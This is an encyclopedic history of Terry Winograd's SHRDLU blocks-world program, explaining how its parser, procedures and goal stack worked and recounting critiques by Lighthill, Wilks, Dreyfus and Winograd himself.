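# SHRDLU and Terry Winograd's later critique of artificial intelligence

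## What SHRDLU did and why it became famous

SHRDLU was a computer program that held typed conversations in English about a table of toy blocks. Terry Winograd wrote it between 1968 and 1970, as a doctoral student at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A user could tell the program to move the blocks, ask where objects were and why it had moved them, and teach it new words. The table, the blocks and the arm that moved them were simulated in the computer and shown on a screen. The name comes from the Linotype typesetting machine, whose keys followed the frequency of letters in English, beginning with ETAOIN SHRDLU.

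In the early 1970s SHRDLU was one of the best-known demonstrations of artificial intelligence (AI). Winograd later moved to Stanford University, where he co-directed a group on human-computer interaction and advised Larry Page, who later co-founded Google, according to the biographical note in Stanford's *Winograd (Terry Allen) Papers, 1963-2006*. He also turned against the approach behind his program, and in 1986 he and Fernando Flores published their case against it in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*.

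### The laboratory and its micro-worlds

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert led the MIT laboratory, which was partly funded by the US Department of Defense's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). They believed that an intelligence consists of many separate parts that interact. They did not expect a single principle to explain it the way Newton's laws explain the orbits of planets, so they thought research had to proceed part by part. Their working hypothesis for language, described in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (1973), was that researchers must find out how to make a machine understand anything at all before it can understand English. Researchers should therefore start with a "mini-world" simple enough for the machine to know thoroughly, then write programs that handle complicated English about that world. Such a domain is usually called a micro-world.

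The laboratory's main micro-world was the blocks world, a table with a few plain shapes on it. Researchers first used it for robotics and machine vision. In 1965 and 1966 the laboratory's programs built towers from real blocks under visual control, as long as the light was good and no block hid another. By 1973 MIT researchers in logic, language, vision and robotics were all using the blocks world.

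Language itself gave Winograd a further reason to keep SHRDLU's world small. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973), he considered a sentence in which Sam and Bill wanted to take the girls to the movies, but they had no money. Readers take "they" to mean Sam and Bill because the person who invites usually pays, a fact that no rule of grammar supplies. A program therefore needs knowledge of the world even to interpret a pronoun, but Winograd thought it would be folly to try to give it everything a person knows. He instead chose a tiny piece of the world and gave the program this kind of background knowledge about it.

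Winograd used symbolic AI, an approach that builds intelligence from explicit symbols for facts and hand-written rules or procedures for using them. For example, SHRDLU stored the facts that the object B1 is a block, that B1 is red, and that B2 supports B3. It worked by combining such statements, not by reading answers off an image of the table. If a command required a block with a clear top and the stored facts showed that a pyramid stood on it, a procedure could find the pyramid and look for a free place to put it. A person can read a symbolic program's facts and procedures and trace why it acted as it did. But somebody has to write them, and larger domains require more work. One doctoral student could do the work for SHRDLU because its domain was limited to a table of blocks.

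Earlier programs had also produced plausible exchanges in English, and Winograd took care to distinguish his own from them in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd 1974), the text of talks he gave in Tokyo that March. STUDENT, which Daniel Bobrow wrote at MIT in 1964, solved school algebra word problems by turning sentences into equations. It matched whole phrases, so "the number of customers Tom gets" became a variable, and if a later sentence asked how many people buy things from Tom, STUDENT could not connect the two.

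ELIZA, by Joseph Weizenbaum, imitated a psychiatrist while doing as little analysis as possible. When a user typed "I am" followed by some phrase, ELIZA printed "How long have you been" and the same phrase, so "I am therefore I think" produced "How long have you been therefore you think". If the user typed the word "mother", ELIZA asked to hear more about the user's family, even if the user had mentioned a prince's mother. People still found the program convincing. Winograd concluded that we read our own ideas of understanding into a program's behaviour, and that a good-looking reply may come from a special-purpose trick.

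That lesson applies to SHRDLU as much as to ELIZA. Winograd wanted more than plausible replies, so he proposed everyday tests of understanding. People have understood a request if they carry it out or try to, and they have understood a fact if they later do something that depends on it. Unlike ELIZA, SHRDLU had something to act on, a table of blocks. If it misinterpreted a request, the user would see it put the wrong block in the wrong place.

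### A session with the program

The user typed on a teletype and watched the arm and the blocks on a television screen. Winograd published a dialogue of 44 numbered lines with a commentary. He composed it as a demonstration, and most lines require a new ability.

The dialogue opens with the command "pick up a big red block". A green block stood on the red one, so the program found a free space, moved the green block there, then lifted the red one and printed "OK". The user then typed "grasp the pyramid". The scene held three pyramids, and the program treated "the" as a sign that the user had one particular object in mind. It therefore moved nothing and printed that it did not understand which pyramid the user meant. Three lines later, the user asked what "the pyramid" was supported by. The program had just named a blue pyramid among the contents of the box, so it interpreted "the pyramid"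 as that one and answered "the box".

The user could also add knowledge. In the best-known case, the user began a question, "does a steeple", and the program interrupted to report that the word was not in its vocabulary. The user typed that a steeple is "a stack which contains two green cubes and a pyramid". Asked whether the scene contained any steeples, the program printed "no". The user then typed "build one". The program took a red cube and two pyramids off a large green cube, then stacked the two green cubes and a tall red pyramid. Nobody had given it instructions for building a steeple. The definition was enough for it to check the scene for steeples and plan how to build one, which required more than filling a slot in a stored sentence.

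Facts about ownership worked in a similar way. The user told the program that they owned the blue pyramid, and that they owned nothing that supports a pyramid. When the user asked whether they owned the box, the program answered "no", because the box had a pyramid in it and therefore supported one. But when the user claimed that there had earlier been five blocks to the left of the box, the program replied that there had been only four and listed them. It could check this claim because it had complete information about where things were, whereas it had no information of its own about ownership and so accepted what the user said.

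In the passage that most resembles a conversation, the user asked when the program had picked up a certain pyramid, and then asked "why" five times in a row. The program first answered that it had done so to get rid of the pyramid. Its next answers were that it did this to clear a cube, to move that cube, and to build the stack the user had originally requested. Its last answer was "because you asked me to". The program took each answer from a record of the goals it had pursued.

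SHRDLU could not answer whether a pyramid can support another pyramid, because the scene contained no example and the program could not inspect its own procedures for the answer. When told to stack two pyramids, it tried and reported that it had failed.

SHRDLU simulated its arm and scene and used no camera. Winograd stated that he had not written the program for use with any real robot, and that its account of language did not depend on the peculiarities of robots. The simulation spared him the problems of vision and grasping that occupied others in the laboratory, and it ensured that the facts about the scene were always complete and correct.

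### Machine and publication

SHRDLU was a program written in Lisp, a language suited to handling symbols. It occupied about 100K of storage and took an average of 10 to 15 seconds to respond to a sentence. In his 1973 chapter, Winograd wrote that it ran on the PDP-10, a Digital Equipment Corporation machine that ran the laboratory's time-sharing system, ITS. Some later accounts put the program on the PDP-6, an older model from the same company, but Winograd's own web page, *SHRDLU*, mentions a PDP-6 only as the computer to which the display screen was attached. Most likely, the program ran on the PDP-10 while the PDP-6 served the screen.

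The work appeared in several forms within two years. Winograd (1970), *Procedures as a representation for data in a computer program*, was a thesis in MIT's Department of Mathematics, with Papert as adviser. The Computer History Museum's catalogue dates it to August 1970. In February 1971 the laboratory issued it as a technical report, Winograd (1971), *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*. In 1972 it came out as a book, *Understanding Natural Language*, and filled an issue of the journal *Cognitive Psychology*. The journal brought the program to people who studied how human beings use language.

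### Admirers and a sceptic

Yorick Wilks, a language researcher at Stanford, where Winograd was by then also working, attributed SHRDLU's "enormous impact" to a gap between two fields in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm* (1974). Before SHRDLU, few AI programs could assign any structure to a reasonably complex English sentence. Linguists had elaborate theories of structure, but those theories did not include inference or knowledge of the world. Wilks's example was "the soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall". Working out that it was the women who fell takes a generalisation about what happens to people who are shot at. SHRDLU combined grammar and inference in one working program, and Wilks thought even a very limited combination of the two was bound to give considerable results. He thought the research was very good, but he also found its reception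 "wholly uncritical" and blamed fashion for some of it.

The most striking praise for SHRDLU came from a critic of the field, James Lighthill. Britain's Science Research Council had asked Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who did not work on AI, for an independent view of the subject. He spent two months reading the literature and talking with researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. It was published early in 1973. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1973) found respectable work in practical automation and in computer models of the brain and mind. He judged that the work meant to connect these two areas, which he called "Building Robots", had failed. A general-purpose problem-solving program seemed to him "as remote as ever".

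Lighthill then added a postscript about Winograd's thesis. He wrote that some researchers would have shared his gloom until the thesis appeared, and had since felt a "resurgence of optimism". He called it exceptionally good, a pleasure to read, and deservedly influential in most areas of AI. He even granted that one could properly describe the program as a robot that its author converses with, and that as a robot it had been far more successful than the machines with real hands and eyes.

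Lighthill did not change his verdict on the field. He observed that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just sufficient for slow conversation about a table-top. He argued that a wider subject would run into what he called the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine items of knowledge grows far faster than the number of items. (Ten facts form about a thousand subsets, and twenty form about a million.) Lighthill had no experiment to show that Winograd's methods would fail in this way, and he was an outsider reporting after a short study. But he could make his argument without belittling the program, and he thought its real contribution was to the study of how people process language.

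The survey caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, according to the overview in the online edition of Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*.

### What the laboratory promised

In their June 1973 proposal to ARPA, Minsky and Papert of MIT presented SHRDLU as the latest "clear break-through" in understanding English. Winograd and his group were to turn the prototype into a documented system that other researchers could use over the ARPA network. Students were rewriting parts of it in Conniver, a newer programming language, to handle hypothetical situations and plausible reasoning. Others were working on a better grammar, a fuller treatment of tense, more coherent replies, and a comparable grammar for German. Outside groups had begun to use SHRDLU as a "front-end" for giving English commands to unrelated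 programs, which Minsky and Papert considered encouraging but minor. They thought a far more important milestone would come when a user could describe extensions to SHRDLU in English and the program could add them to itself.

The firmest commitment was a demonstration combining language, sight and movement. Someone would tell a computer with a camera and a hand that a diode on a circuit board was probably defective, perhaps the third in the row on the left, and ask it to check the part and replace it if necessary. The machine would have no diagram of the board, and the instruction would be in ordinary English that a human technician would accept. Another milestone was a system that could make a cup of instant coffee. Minsky and Papert gave no dates, but wrote that they would be surprised if any milestone took as much as three years. They also believed that the topics the laboratory had already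 considered covered a significant fraction of what intelligence requires. Eighteen months later Wilks reported that Winograd had stopped work on SHRDLU and begun a new system on entirely different principles.

A much bolder forecast from the same period is often quoted. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute called Shakey, Darrach (1970) attributed to Minsky the prediction that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would reach the level of genius. According to historians of AI, Minsky believed the magazine had misquoted him. The article was not carefully written, and it gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

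The 1973 proposal is better evidence of what Minsky was willing to put his name to. It appeared just as the three-to-eight-year period was due to begin, and it proposed a machine that could change a diode. Whatever Minsky told the reporter, other researchers were making grander forecasts. Darrach wrote that others thought the timetable somewhat wishful, and that many said it would take 15 years instead. Lighthill received letters from "able and respected scientists" who thought a general-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s.

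## How SHRDLU turned a sentence into an action

SHRDLU consisted of several programs that called one another while processing a sentence. A parser identified the sentence's grammatical structure, and semantic programs worked out what its words and phrases meant. A deductive system searched the facts about the table and planned the arm's movements, and a smaller set of programs composed the replies. Winograd reported in his thesis that, with a vocabulary of about 200 words, SHRDLU's knowledge of English occupied 22,500 words of computer memory. Its knowledge of the blocks world occupied 16,500, and the data describing the scene occupied only 2,500.

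### Facts and procedures

The database held short statements in a fixed form. Each one names a relation and then the things it relates, as in these examples from Winograd's 1973 chapter:

```
(IS B1 BLOCK)
(AT B1 (LOCATION 100 100 0))
(SUPPORT B1 B2)
(CLEARTOP B2)
(CAUSE EVENT27 EVENT29)
```

The third line means that B1 supports B2, and the fourth that nothing stands on B2. When the arm moved an object, special procedures deleted the statements that had become false and added the new ones. In SHRDLU's crude physics, objects could not rotate, and each rested on the one thing directly below its centre of gravity, so the program could not recognise that a block laid across two others, like a simple bridge, had any support.

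Statements like these describe the table at one moment. SHRDLU stored more general knowledge, such as how to clear the top of a block, as small programs, an approach called procedural representation. The procedure for clearing an object first checks whether anything stands on it. If something does, it calls another procedure to get rid of it, then checks again. Once nothing is left, it adds a statement to the database that the object has a clear top.

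The usual alternative to procedures was to write knowledge as logical formulas and let one general method draw conclusions from them. Winograd objected that formulas don't specify how to go about a proof. He imagined a rule that a student's thesis is acceptable if it is long or contains a persuasive argument. A sensible examiner checks the length first, perhaps from the table of contents, because that may save reading the thesis. A general theorem-prover might spend its time evaluating how persuasive every argument in its database is. A procedure can specify which check comes first.

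Procedures also made it easier to keep track of changes. To record a move, SHRDLU erased the old position and stored the new one. In the logical systems of the time, each statement about a position was labeled with the state of the world in which it held. After every move, these systems needed a chain of deductions to show that the untouched blocks had not moved.

Winograd gave up completeness, the guarantee that a method will eventually find a proof if one exists, to get these advantages. He thought this was no loss because a complete method given a false statement has to try every possible proof before it can stop, while a procedure can stop when further search looks pointless.

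### Finding a red cube by backtracking

SHRDLU's procedures for the blocks world were written in Micro-Planner, a reduced version of Carl Hewitt's Planner language. Winograd, Gerald Sussman and Eugene Charniak wrote Micro-Planner. Its programs consist largely of goals. For each goal, Micro-Planner searches the database for a matching statement, and if there is none, it can look for a procedure that would achieve the goal.

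Winograd represented the meaning of "a red cube which supports a pyramid" as a program of five goals, one to a line. Put into words, they are:

```
1. Find a block, X1.
2. Check that X1 is red.
3. Check that X1 has equal sides.
4. Find a pyramid, X2.
5. Check that X1 supports X2.
```

X1 and X2 are variables, which the search fills with objects. In slightly simplified Micro-Planner notation, the first line is `(GOAL (IS ?X1 BLOCK))`.

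Suppose the database lists three blocks in the order B5, B7, B1. B5 is green, B7 is a red cube with nothing on it, and B1 is a red cube with the pyramid B2 on top. Another pyramid, B4, is in the box. The first line tries B5, and the second line fails because B5 is green. Micro-Planner goes back to its last choice, B5, and tries B7 instead. B7 is red and a cube, so the search reaches the fourth line and picks a pyramid, say B4. The fifth line fails because B7 does not support B4. The last choice is now the pyramid, so Micro-Planner tries B2, which also fails. No pyramids are left, so it goes back further, replaces B7 with B1, and tries the pyramids again. B4 fails, B2 succeeds, and the search ends with B1 as the red cube.

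When a search fails, Micro-Planner backtracks, which means it returns to the last choice and tries another option. It does this automatically, so the five lines contain no instructions for it. That kept the program for a phrase about as simple as the phrase.

If X1 already stands for a particular object, such as B7, the same five lines check whether that object fits the description. SHRDLU could therefore use the program for a phrase in a command, a question or a statement. Other phrases needed small changes to the program. For "which supports every pyramid", it searched for a pyramid that the object did not support, and the description fitted if it found none.

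SHRDLU also turned some of the user's statements into procedures. In the thesis version of the dialogue, the user typed that they liked blocks that are not red but did not like anything that supports a pyramid. SHRDLU turned this sentence into two new procedures for working out what the user liked.

### A grammar made of programs

To build such programs from typed English, SHRDLU first had to work out the sentence's grammatical structure. Grammars for computers were usually lists of rules, such as that a noun phrase consists of a determiner (a word like "the") followed by a noun. Winograd designed a language called PROGRAMMAR, in which this rule becomes an instruction to find a noun phrase by looking for a determiner and then a noun. His English grammar had one program for clauses and one each for word groups built around nouns, verbs, prepositions and adjectives.

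SHRDLU's grammar followed the systemic grammar of Michael Halliday, a linguist at the University of London. Halliday described a sentence as the result of a series of choices. For example, a main clause must be a statement, a command or a question, and a question must be a yes-or-no question or use a word such as "which" or "why". The parser labelled each part of a sentence with the choices that applied to it, called features.

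The rival approach, transformational grammar, derived "Sally saw the squirrel" and "Did Sally see the squirrel?" from almost identical underlying structures. In systemic grammar, the two sentences share most of their features but differ in whether they are labeled a statement or a question. Winograd preferred systemic grammar because it labeled the features that matter for meaning, so SHRDLU's semantic programs could look for the label "question" instead of inferring it from the shape of a syntax tree.

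The first command of the dialogue, "pick up a big red block", illustrates how the parser works. The clause program finds a verb at the start, which suggests a command. The dictionary lists "pick" as a verb that can combine with a second word, so the program checks the next word and finds "up". The entry for "pick up" requires one object, so the noun-group program starts. It reads "a" and skips the search for a number, since English has no phrases like "a next three blocks". It collects "big" and "red" as adjectives, accepts "block" as the noun, and checks that "a" and "block" are both singular. No words remain, so the parse is complete.

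Winograd considered blind backtracking far too wasteful for English, so PROGRAMMAR did not backtrack automatically as Micro-Planner did. When a grammar program failed, it could report the reason, and the grammar specified what to try next. In "Was the typewriter sitting on the cake?", the parser may first take "the typewriter sitting on the cake" as the subject, which leaves no words for the rest of the verb. It then shortens the subject until the sentence parses.

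Winograd's parser handled all the sample sentences that another researcher, Thorne, had published for a different parser, taking at most five seconds for each. But its grammar dealt little with emotion or emphasis, which hardly arise in talk about blocks. It also always read "A and B or C" as A together with either B or C, even if the user meant either A and B together or C alone.

### Word meanings

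SHRDLU's dictionary gave each word a list of grammatical features and a definition that the semantic programs could run. The definition of "cube" specified a block with equal sides and carried the semantic markers "manipulable" and "rectangular". These markers are rough category labels that let a program quickly rule out unsuitable combinations of words.

Markers also helped SHRDLU choose between meanings of a word. If a box contains a pyramid, the pyramid is inside it, but if a stack contains a cube, the cube is part of the stack. The definition of "contain" covered both cases, and SHRDLU chose between them by checking whether the subject was marked as a container or as a construction, such as a stack or row.

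When the user asked whether the table could pick up blocks, SHRDLU answered "no", because "pick up" required an animate subject and the table had the marker "inanimate". Winograd's thesis calls this a nonsensical question "which therefore must be false". This meant SHRDLU gave a meaningless question the same answer as a sensible question about something impossible.

Because definitions were programs, they could select a verb's meaning based on its object as well as check labels. When the object was a single block, "pick up" meant grasping the block and raising the hand. If the user typed "pick up all of your toys", the same definition gave the meaning "put away", and SHRDLU would pack everything into the box.

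The parser followed one grammatical structure at a time, but the semantic programs considered several word meanings at once. The course notes *Winograd's SHRDLU* illustrate this with "the green ball". "Green" can mean coloured green, unripe or inexperienced, and "ball" can mean a round object or a dance. An unripe or inexperienced dance makes no sense, so the coloured round object remains. Four words with three meanings each give 81 combinations, so it was important to discard the bad ones early.

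### The blue pyramid

The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" shows how these parts worked together. The grammar allows two readings. "On the block" may describe the pyramid, so that the arm should put the pyramid that is on the block into the box. Or it may be part of the destination, so that the arm should put the pyramid onto the block that is in the box.

The parser first proposed "the blue pyramid on the block" as a noun group. Before parsing continued, a semantic program checked whether the phrase made sense. The word "the" implies a particular object, so the program searched the database for one. It found no blue pyramid on a block, so SHRDLU sent the parser back to find a different noun group. The parser chose the shorter phrase "the blue pyramid" and took the remaining words, "on the block in the box", as a single phrase for the destination. SHRDLU put the pyramid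 on the block and printed "OK".

If the blue pyramid had been on a block outside the box, the first noun group would have passed the check and the same command would have meant something else. Grammar alone could not determine the right reading, because that depended on where the blocks were.

SHRDLU ran grammar, meaning and deduction together, so it could drop a bad reading as soon as it had a complete phrase to check. A simpler program that parsed the whole sentence, then worked out its meaning, and then consulted the facts would have to choose a structure before checking what is on the table, or carry every possible structure forward. The interaction between these three parts was SHRDLU's main technical idea, and Winograd considered it more important than any of the parts alone. Earlier programs had used meaning to guide their parsers in limited ways, but SHRDLU did so at every level of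 the sentence.

General knowledge could also guide the parser. In "I rode down the street in a car", a parser may group "the street in a car" as a noun group. A semantic program can reject this grouping because cars do not contain streets, and the parser then attaches "in a car" to "rode".

The check on the blue pyramid worked because the database listed every object on the table. If a search found no such pyramid, there was none. A person who hears about an unfamiliar pyramid on a block cannot conclude that it doesn't exist, since it may be in another room.

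### "It", "one" and "the"

Many words in the dialogue referred to things from earlier sentences. SHRDLU recorded when each object was mentioned, and the definitions of words such as "it", "one" and "the" were procedures that consulted this record. For "the", the procedure looked for a single object that fitted the description. If several did, it tried to use the conversation to choose one. So SHRDLU could not tell which object "the pyramid" meant near the start of the dialogue, but could after it had mentioned a particular pyramid itself.

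The procedure for "one" searched for an earlier description and determined how much of it to reuse. In "a big red block and a little one", the second object is a little red block, so the procedure had to keep "red" but drop "big", which contrasts with "little". Later in the dialogue, the user asked about "a large block" and then typed "put a small one onto the green cube which supports a pyramid". SHRDLU interpreted "a small one" as a small block.

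SHRDLU used several rules of thumb to work out what "it" referred to. One was that the subject of the previous sentence was a more likely candidate than something deep inside a long phrase. Another was based on the assumption that people do not ask questions they have just answered themselves. In Winograd's examples, if a user asks "Is there a block on a green table?" and then "What color is it?", "it" means the block. If the first question is "Is there a green block on a table?", "it" means the table, because the user has already given the block's colour.

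In a harder case from the thesis dialogue, the user asked "what color is it?" just after SHRDLU had mentioned "the green pyramid" in an answer. The pyramid was the nearest candidate for "it", but nobody would ask the colour of something just described as green. SHRDLU therefore searched further back in the dialogue, printed which object it had selected, and answered "red".

When these rules did not clearly favor one meaning, SHRDLU asked the user to choose. For example, the user's question "how many things are on top of green cubes?" could refer to things directly on the cubes or to anything higher up as well. SHRDLU printed both options, using paraphrases that Winograd had stored with the definition of "on". The rules took very little account of the user's purposes, and SHRDLU's model of what the user knew came from what the user had typed.

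### Goals, "why" and "how"

Once SHRDLU had turned a command into a Micro-Planner program, it ran the program. Winograd traced what happens if the command is to grasp B1 while the hand is holding B2. The GRASP procedure first checks that B1 is something the hand can move and that the hand is not already holding it. It then finds B2 in the hand and sets a new goal, to get rid of B2. That procedure tries to put B2 on the table, which means finding an empty place and moving the hand there. At this point SHRDLU has five goals in progress, each one serving the goal above it:

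```
(GRASP B1)
(GET-RID-OF B2)
(PUTON B2 TABLE1)
(PUT B2 (453 201 0))
(MOVEHAND (553 301 100))
```

This list is called a goal stack. The numbers are positions in the simulated space. B2 and the hand have different coordinates, probably because SHRDLU recorded an object's position by its front lower left corner, while the hand held it from above.

SHRDLU kept selected parts of this structure of goals after it finished an action, and used them to answer questions. To answer "why", it moved up one level. If the user asked why it had put B2 on the table, the goal above was GET-RID-OF, so it answered "to get rid of it". If the user asked why it had done that, the next goal up was GRASP, so it answered that it had done so to grasp B1, which it described by shape, size and colour. The top level held only the user's command, so the chain of "why" questions in the dialogue ended with "because you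 asked me to".

SHRDLU answered "how" questions by listing the goals one level down. When the user asked how it had built a stack of three blocks, it said it had placed each block in turn. It didn't mention taking a small pyramid off one of them, because that action was further down. It answered "when" questions by naming the main goal it had been working on at the time.

The answers were accurate within these limits because they came from the goals that had produced the actions. But the stack recorded the purpose of each action and no comparison of alternatives, so it could show that SHRDLU put B2 down to free the hand, but not why SHRDLU chose one empty place on the table over another.

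SHRDLU could run its procedures but not examine them, so it answered "I don't know" when the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid. It could say that a block can support a pyramid only because the scene contained an example. This was a drawback of storing knowledge as procedures. If Winograd had stored a statement that nothing can stand on a pyramid, SHRDLU could have used it both to plan and to answer the question.

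### Composing the reply

The programs that composed replies were comparatively simple. SHRDLU needed a narrower range of English for its answers than for its input, because a user can follow many different wordings. To describe an object, it took the basic noun, such as "block", from the IS statement in the database and added properties such as size and colour. It usually stopped at a phrase like "a large green cube". But there were two large green cubes, so if the user asked which cube was on the table, SHRDLU answered "the large green one which supports the red pyramid".

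SHRDLU also replaced repeated nouns with words such as "it" and "one", and sometimes added information the user was likely to want. When the user asked whether a cube was supported, SHRDLU answered "yes, by the table".

Some replies skipped this process. At the end of the dialogue, the user types "thank you" and SHRDLU prints "you're welcome!". The word "thank" started a special program that checked whether the next word was "you". If it was, the program abandoned the parse and printed the stock reply, much as ELIZA did with the word "mother".

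## Why SHRDLU did not extend beyond its blocks

Winograd was among the first to list what SHRDLU could not do. In his Tokyo lectures of March 1974, he said he would now do many things in the program very differently. SHRDLU could not handle hypothetical statements, so a user could not ask what would happen if the arm took the red block away. It accepted only a few kinds of factual statement, and it could not talk about acts of speaking. Winograd attributed these gaps to how little he had tackled so far, and they did not make him doubt the underlying model. He was more worried that grammar directed the whole process of understanding and that the program had almost no model of what the speaker wanted.

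SHRDLU checked meanings and facts while it parsed, but it always started with a grammatical structure proposed by the parser. People are more flexible. They picture an accident when they hear "skid, crash, hospital", even without grammar to guide them. They also understand "Then the other one did the same thing to it" by relying mostly on grammar, since the individual words give them almost no information.

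Winograd compared understanding a sentence to doing a jigsaw puzzle. People sometimes try a piece because of its shape and sometimes because it is red, and if an elephant is emerging, they may look for a tail. SHRDLU always started with the shape, which stands for grammar, and then checked the colours, which stand for the meanings of words. A program by Roger Schank's group at Stanford worked in the opposite order. Neither program could switch to whichever clue was most useful at the moment.

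The other fault is clearest in an example from Winograd's 1973 chapter, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." On its own, the sentence slightly suggests that the bottle broke. If the speaker has just asked where the toolbox is, "it" means the table, because people don't use tools to mend a Coke bottle. If the speaker has asked for the furniture polish, "it" means the bottle, because spilled Coke damages a table's surface and there would be no sense in polishing a broken table. The hearer assumes that the sentence explains the request and picks the reading that does.

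Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. The speaker might have broken the table, mended it, and now want polish to hide the repair, but then they would almost surely have mentioned the repair. Winograd thought that people tend to keep talking about the same thing, and that SHRDLU's preference for the subject of the previous sentence only approximated this pattern. The approximation was often good enough in conversations about the blocks world, since users wanted little except to move blocks and get answers about them.

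### Brittleness and the cost of adding knowledge

Winograd also described a fault common to the language programs of the time, which he called brittleness. A brittle program fails completely when an input differs slightly from what it expects. One wrong word or punctuation mark, or one missing fact, can be enough, even though a person would work out what the speaker must have meant. Winograd was talking about computer systems in general, but SHRDLU's reaction to the word "steeple" is a mild example. The program stopped the user halfway through the question, whereas people learn most of their vocabulary by hearing unfamiliar words in sentences they can otherwise follow.

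The obvious way to extend SHRDLU was to give it more knowledge. Winograd said that translating a newspaper, for instance, would require all the varied knowledge that a person brings to the task. In his third lecture, he explained why adding knowledge was hard. Logical formulas are independent of one another, so a programmer can add a fact without changing the rest. But the programs that reasoned with such formulas were very slow, and they usually worked with fewer than a hundred facts, often fewer than ten. Ordinary programs run efficiently even when they are large, but their parts depend on one another, so changing one subroutine can have far-reaching effects on others that use it.

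SHRDLU's procedural representation had some of this second problem. Micro-Planner reduced it, because a procedure could state a goal without naming the procedure that would achieve it. But the grammar and the word definitions were programs that called other programs directly, so a larger vocabulary would have meant writing more definitions and checking more interactions between them.

### Wilks's criticisms and his defence

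In his survey of December 1974, Wilks set out the case critics could make against SHRDLU. He estimated its vocabulary at about 175 words, slightly below the 200 given in Winograd's thesis. With so few words, SHRDLU rarely had to deal with the ambiguity of ordinary English. Wilks imagined a version in which "block" could also mean an obstruction or a mental inhibition, and he doubted that SHRDLU's rules could choose the right meaning in context. He gave a similar pair of sentences in which someone either puts a key in the lock, where "lock" probably means a door lock, or throws it in the lock, where it may mean a lock on a river.

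He also pointed out that the blocks world was closed and strictly deductive. If Winograd had added gravity, an object pushed off its support would have had to fall. But in Wilks's sentence about soldiers firing at women, readers know who fell because people who are shot tend to fall, though they do not have to.

Conclusions of this kind may turn out to be wrong, so a program must be able to withdraw them. Winograd's lectures describe a method that Drew McDermott of MIT had proposed for this. If a program learns that Fred is a bird and cannot fly, it may suppose that Fred is a penguin and therefore lives in Antarctica. If it then learns that Fred lives in Sydney, it has to suppose that Fred is in a zoo or give up the idea that Fred is a penguin. SHRDLU never had to make such guesses about its table.

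Wilks's most damaging criticism was of SHRDLU's definition of "pick up" as a procedure for grasping an object and raising the arm. This definition would not help anyone understand "I picked up my bags from the platform and ran for the train". Wilks argued that it described one use of the verb and not its meaning. He compared it to a man picking up a volunteer from the audience by hauling her onto the stage with a rope held in his teeth, which is a case of picking someone up but does not belong in a dictionary. SHRDLU's other meaning for the verb, "put away", was also a procedure for the arm. On this view, SHRDLU's semantics had more to do with organising a robot's goals than with English.

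Wilks did not think these points settled the matter, because nobody had shown that SHRDLU's structures could not accommodate the missing abilities. Even if they could not, he thought the program would still matter for its original control structure and for combining knowledge of language and of the world in a working system. He objected to how quickly AI researchers were moving on, and repeated an American professor's joke that the field had an affair with somebody's work every year or two, with no reasons for falling in love or out of it.

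Wilks's survey also contains evidence that a program could have a narrow domain without being especially fragile. LUNAR, by William Woods, answered geologists' questions about the chemical content of Moon rocks. Woods and Winograd had both argued in print that their systems were essentially equivalent, and Wilks thought they were probably right. Yet he called LUNAR one of the most robust systems in actual use, because it depended less than its rivals on the particular questions users asked. This suggests that some of SHRDLU's brittleness came from a lack of finishing work rather than from its basic methods.

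### How Winograd prepared the demonstration

Two decades after he wrote SHRDLU, Winograd told Arthur Norberg in an interview for the Charles Babbage Institute that he had gone through the program's dialogue "very carefully", "line by line" (*Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, 1991). He said the program had "some probability" of answering other questions, and a fairly good chance if they resembled the prepared ones in wording and subject. But he had not tried to make SHRDLU into a program that other people could use to move blocks around.

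According to Winograd, there was "no pressure ... whatsoever" to make SHRDLU work more generally, because the pressure was for something he could demonstrate. He compared this to "demo or die", the motto of Nicholas Negroponte's Media Lab at MIT. He thought that AI had suffered from this attitude, which led to "Potemkin villages", programs that looked good in a demonstration but had too little behind them to work more generally.

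Winograd was speaking from memory in 1991, after years as a public critic of symbolic AI, but his account fits the published dialogue, in which almost every line introduces a new ability. SHRDLU did parse the sentences and search for the answers as he had described, so his account does not mean the dialogue was faked. But 44 chosen lines cannot show how often the program would have failed on a stranger's questions. Winograd's remark about pressure fits his years as a student better than the period just afterwards, when Minsky and Papert were promising ARPA a version that other researchers could use.

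### Could micro-worlds be joined together?

More finishing work might have produced a dependable program for talking about blocks, but the laboratory expected much more. Minsky and Papert planned to study intelligence part by part, assuming that researchers could later combine what they had built in simple settings. They knew these settings were unrealistic, and in a 1970 proposal to ARPA they had called a micro-world a fairyland, so simplified that almost any statement about it would be false of the real world. Winograd also expected general lessons from blocks. He thought only a very small subject would let him address the general question of how people use language about objects and events in a continuing conversation.

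Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought this was a mistake. He had criticised AI since the 1960s, and he discussed micro-worlds in the introduction to the 1979 edition of his book *What Computers Can't Do*. Dreyfus argued that a micro-world is a self-contained set of facts and rules, and that nothing in everyday life is self-contained in this way. People speak of "the world of business" or "the world of the theatre", but each of these is a specialised part of a way of life that its members already share, not a separate unit that can be added to others to make up the everyday world. To understand business, a person must already know something about what people want, what a promise is, and why someone might be embarrassed about a debt. A programmer who describes business as a micro-world has to leave out most of this knowledge, and combining the result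 with other micro-worlds will not supply it.

For example, SHRDLU could infer that the user did not own the box, but nobody in the blocks world could buy, lend or steal anything, and owning a pyramid did not affect what anyone was allowed to do with it. Adding a micro-world of shopping would supply prices and purchases, but the program would still need information about why people mind when someone takes their things.

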